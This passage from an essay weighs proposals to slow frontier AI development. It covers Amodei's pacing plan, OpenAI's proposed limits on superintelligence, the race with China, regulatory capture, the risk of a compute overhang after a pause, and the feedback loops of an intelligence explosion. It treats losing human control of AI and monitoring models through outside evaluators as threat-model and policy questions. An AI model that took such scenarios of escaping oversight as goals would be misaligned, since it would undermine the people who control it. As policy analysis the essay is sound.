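On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI can surpass people. These limits could rise as safeguards improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Altman, who had announced a year earlier that the takeoff had started, said he loves technological acceleration, "but I love people more", according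 to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Companies could agree not to pass a given score until they can reliably monitor their models. But the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models can improve a model's capabilities without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could have missed the acceleration of 2024. OpenAI would also use other tests, and their quality would matter more.

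Jensen Huang opposed slowing down. When an interviewer asked in September about a slowdown and its effect on competition with China, he answered, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also said Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts his call for speed with his advice weeks earlier that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. He had since put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. His advice and his call for speed are compatible if he thinks a company should slow down when it has a problem while the others carry on. That approach wouldn't help if one company's problem could harm everyone.

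President Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" and that slowing down would give China the advantage. But his administration was open to some precautions. Amodei notes that the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released after his first essay, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Others think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely but doesn't show why. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it.

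Nearly everyone in this dispute has an interest in the outcome. Huang sells chips, and a slower industry might buy fewer of them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for pacing. Karpf accepts many of Amodei's concerns but concludes that people should stop trusting him with so much power. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% in a day when it announced its training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise makes the delay look less like a sacrifice, though it doesn't prove that investors liked the delay.

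### Would China take the lead?

Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The small lead over China limits how much the United States could slow down alone. If American companies halved their pace for a year and Chinese companies didn't change theirs, the lead would shrink by about six months, which could be the whole lead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the lead he describes, so his plan needs either Chinese cooperation or a way to hold Chinese companies back.

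The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and preventing unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. thezvi supports three bills on chip controls and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, because catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, slower progress in America would slow them down too. The lead would then shrink by less than if Chinese progress continued at the same pace, though nobody knows by how much.

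Restricting China's access to chips while asking for its cooperation is awkward. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Still, the US and Chinese governments set up an AI incident hotline in September, which suggests that they can cooperate on safety while competing. A deal to slow AI development would be much harder to check. Satellite images can reveal large data centres but not what their chips are computing, so each side would need inspectors or chips that report their own use.

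Trump's argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. If the winner might lose control, winning is worth less, and China has as much reason as the United States to avoid a careless race. If the risk of losing control is tiny, as Huang believes, coming second is the bigger danger. Competition with China gives the United States more to lose by slowing down alone, but deciding how fast to go still requires an estimate of that risk.

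### Who would benefit from the rules?

Some accelerationists suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says regulation would let companies that can afford large legal teams write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

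The worry about officials is reasonable, and Amodei's preference for outside evaluators only partly answers it. thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their evaluators the full access that employees have, because they want to protect trade secrets. He also expects companies to find ways around the required risk reports.

How much a slowdown would hurt competition depends on the rule. Expensive paperwork favours large companies, although a newcomer that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford the paperwork too. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier mostly slows the leader and lets others catch up. An agreement among the top companies on how fast to improve their models is more troubling, since it could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

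Opponents of regulation have spent heavily on politics. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen's firm a16z and Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. But this spending hasn't reliably produced the laws they want. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Brockman's essay with Altman also shows that someone can oppose many AI laws and still want limits on superintelligence.

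The argument over state laws continues. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, whereas many companies prefer one national standard. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, says calls for restrictions are growing as power is about to shift in Washington. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump will still be able to veto bills.

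Dean Ball fears that AI rules could go too far. In Hyperdimensional, he compares the fear of self-improving AI to a climate movement that began by opposing carbon emissions and, in his view, came to treat energy use itself as a disease. American nuclear power shows that this can happen, since people who worried about its dangers helped prolong the use of fossil fuels. This is a good reason to target the most dangerous uses of AI and to give restrictions an end date.

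### Would a pause store up a bigger jump?

If companies stopped training new models but kept buying chips, the first model after the pause could be much more powerful than the last one before it. If the computing power available for training kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the first run after a two-year pause might use 16 to 25 times as much as the last, and society would have to adapt to two years of progress at once. Researchers would also have had less practice with models of intermediate strength, and Barnett considers such practice the main way that AI becomes safe.

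This is a serious objection to a long halt that leaves everything else unchanged. But companies buy chips partly because they expect new models to earn money, so a halt would probably reduce their spending. Governments could also limit the size of each training run after the halt, so that companies increase it in steps. And the jump wouldn't necessarily leave AI more advanced than it would have been by that date without a halt.

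The objection is weak against short delays. At 4.5-fold growth a year, computing power rises by only about a fifth in six weeks. A lasting speed limit avoids the problem better than a halt, because under a limit models keep improving and researchers keep learning from them.

### Would an intelligence explosion happen anyway?

Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that if AI can start an intelligence explosion once it passes some threshold, it will eventually pass that threshold even if progress slows. Halving the pace might only move the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt could prevent it, and he doesn't believe a halt is possible. He quotes Vernor Vinge's 1993 warning that banning such technologies "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

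Smith is right that slowing down isn't a permanent solution. But he treats the threshold as a fixed level of AI capability, when it also depends on how companies use AI and what they spend. In the earlier example, progress could sustain itself because the software loop's strength of 0.6 and the 0.5 from loops that run through money added up to more than 1. Limits on spending that cut the second figure to 0.3 would bring the total to 0.9. The same AI systems would then speed up progress without making it self-sustaining, at least until the software loop grew stronger.

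A waiting period can also slow an explosion after it begins. If every new model has to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, the loop can repeat only about four times a year, even if all the other work is instantaneous. Anthropic's current 14-day wait would allow 26 cycles a year. Even with the 90-day wait, progress could still be extremely fast, as with the three-month cycles described earlier. Companies could partly get around the rule by making larger improvements in each cycle or by improving the software around an older model, so regulators would have to watch for both.

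Smith's other objection is that alignment research would immediately fall behind in an explosion, leaving superintelligent AI to decide on its own alignment. If so, researchers would have to do as much of the work as possible beforehand, which makes the years before an explosion more valuable. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in one of the examples based on Bostrom's formula. Delaying the explosion from 2032 to 2037 would then cut the risk to about 12%. This reduction is about twice what is needed to justify a five-year delay, even if AI would otherwise prevent every death. If safety research achieves nothing, Smith is right that the delay only gives people a few more years of ordinary life.
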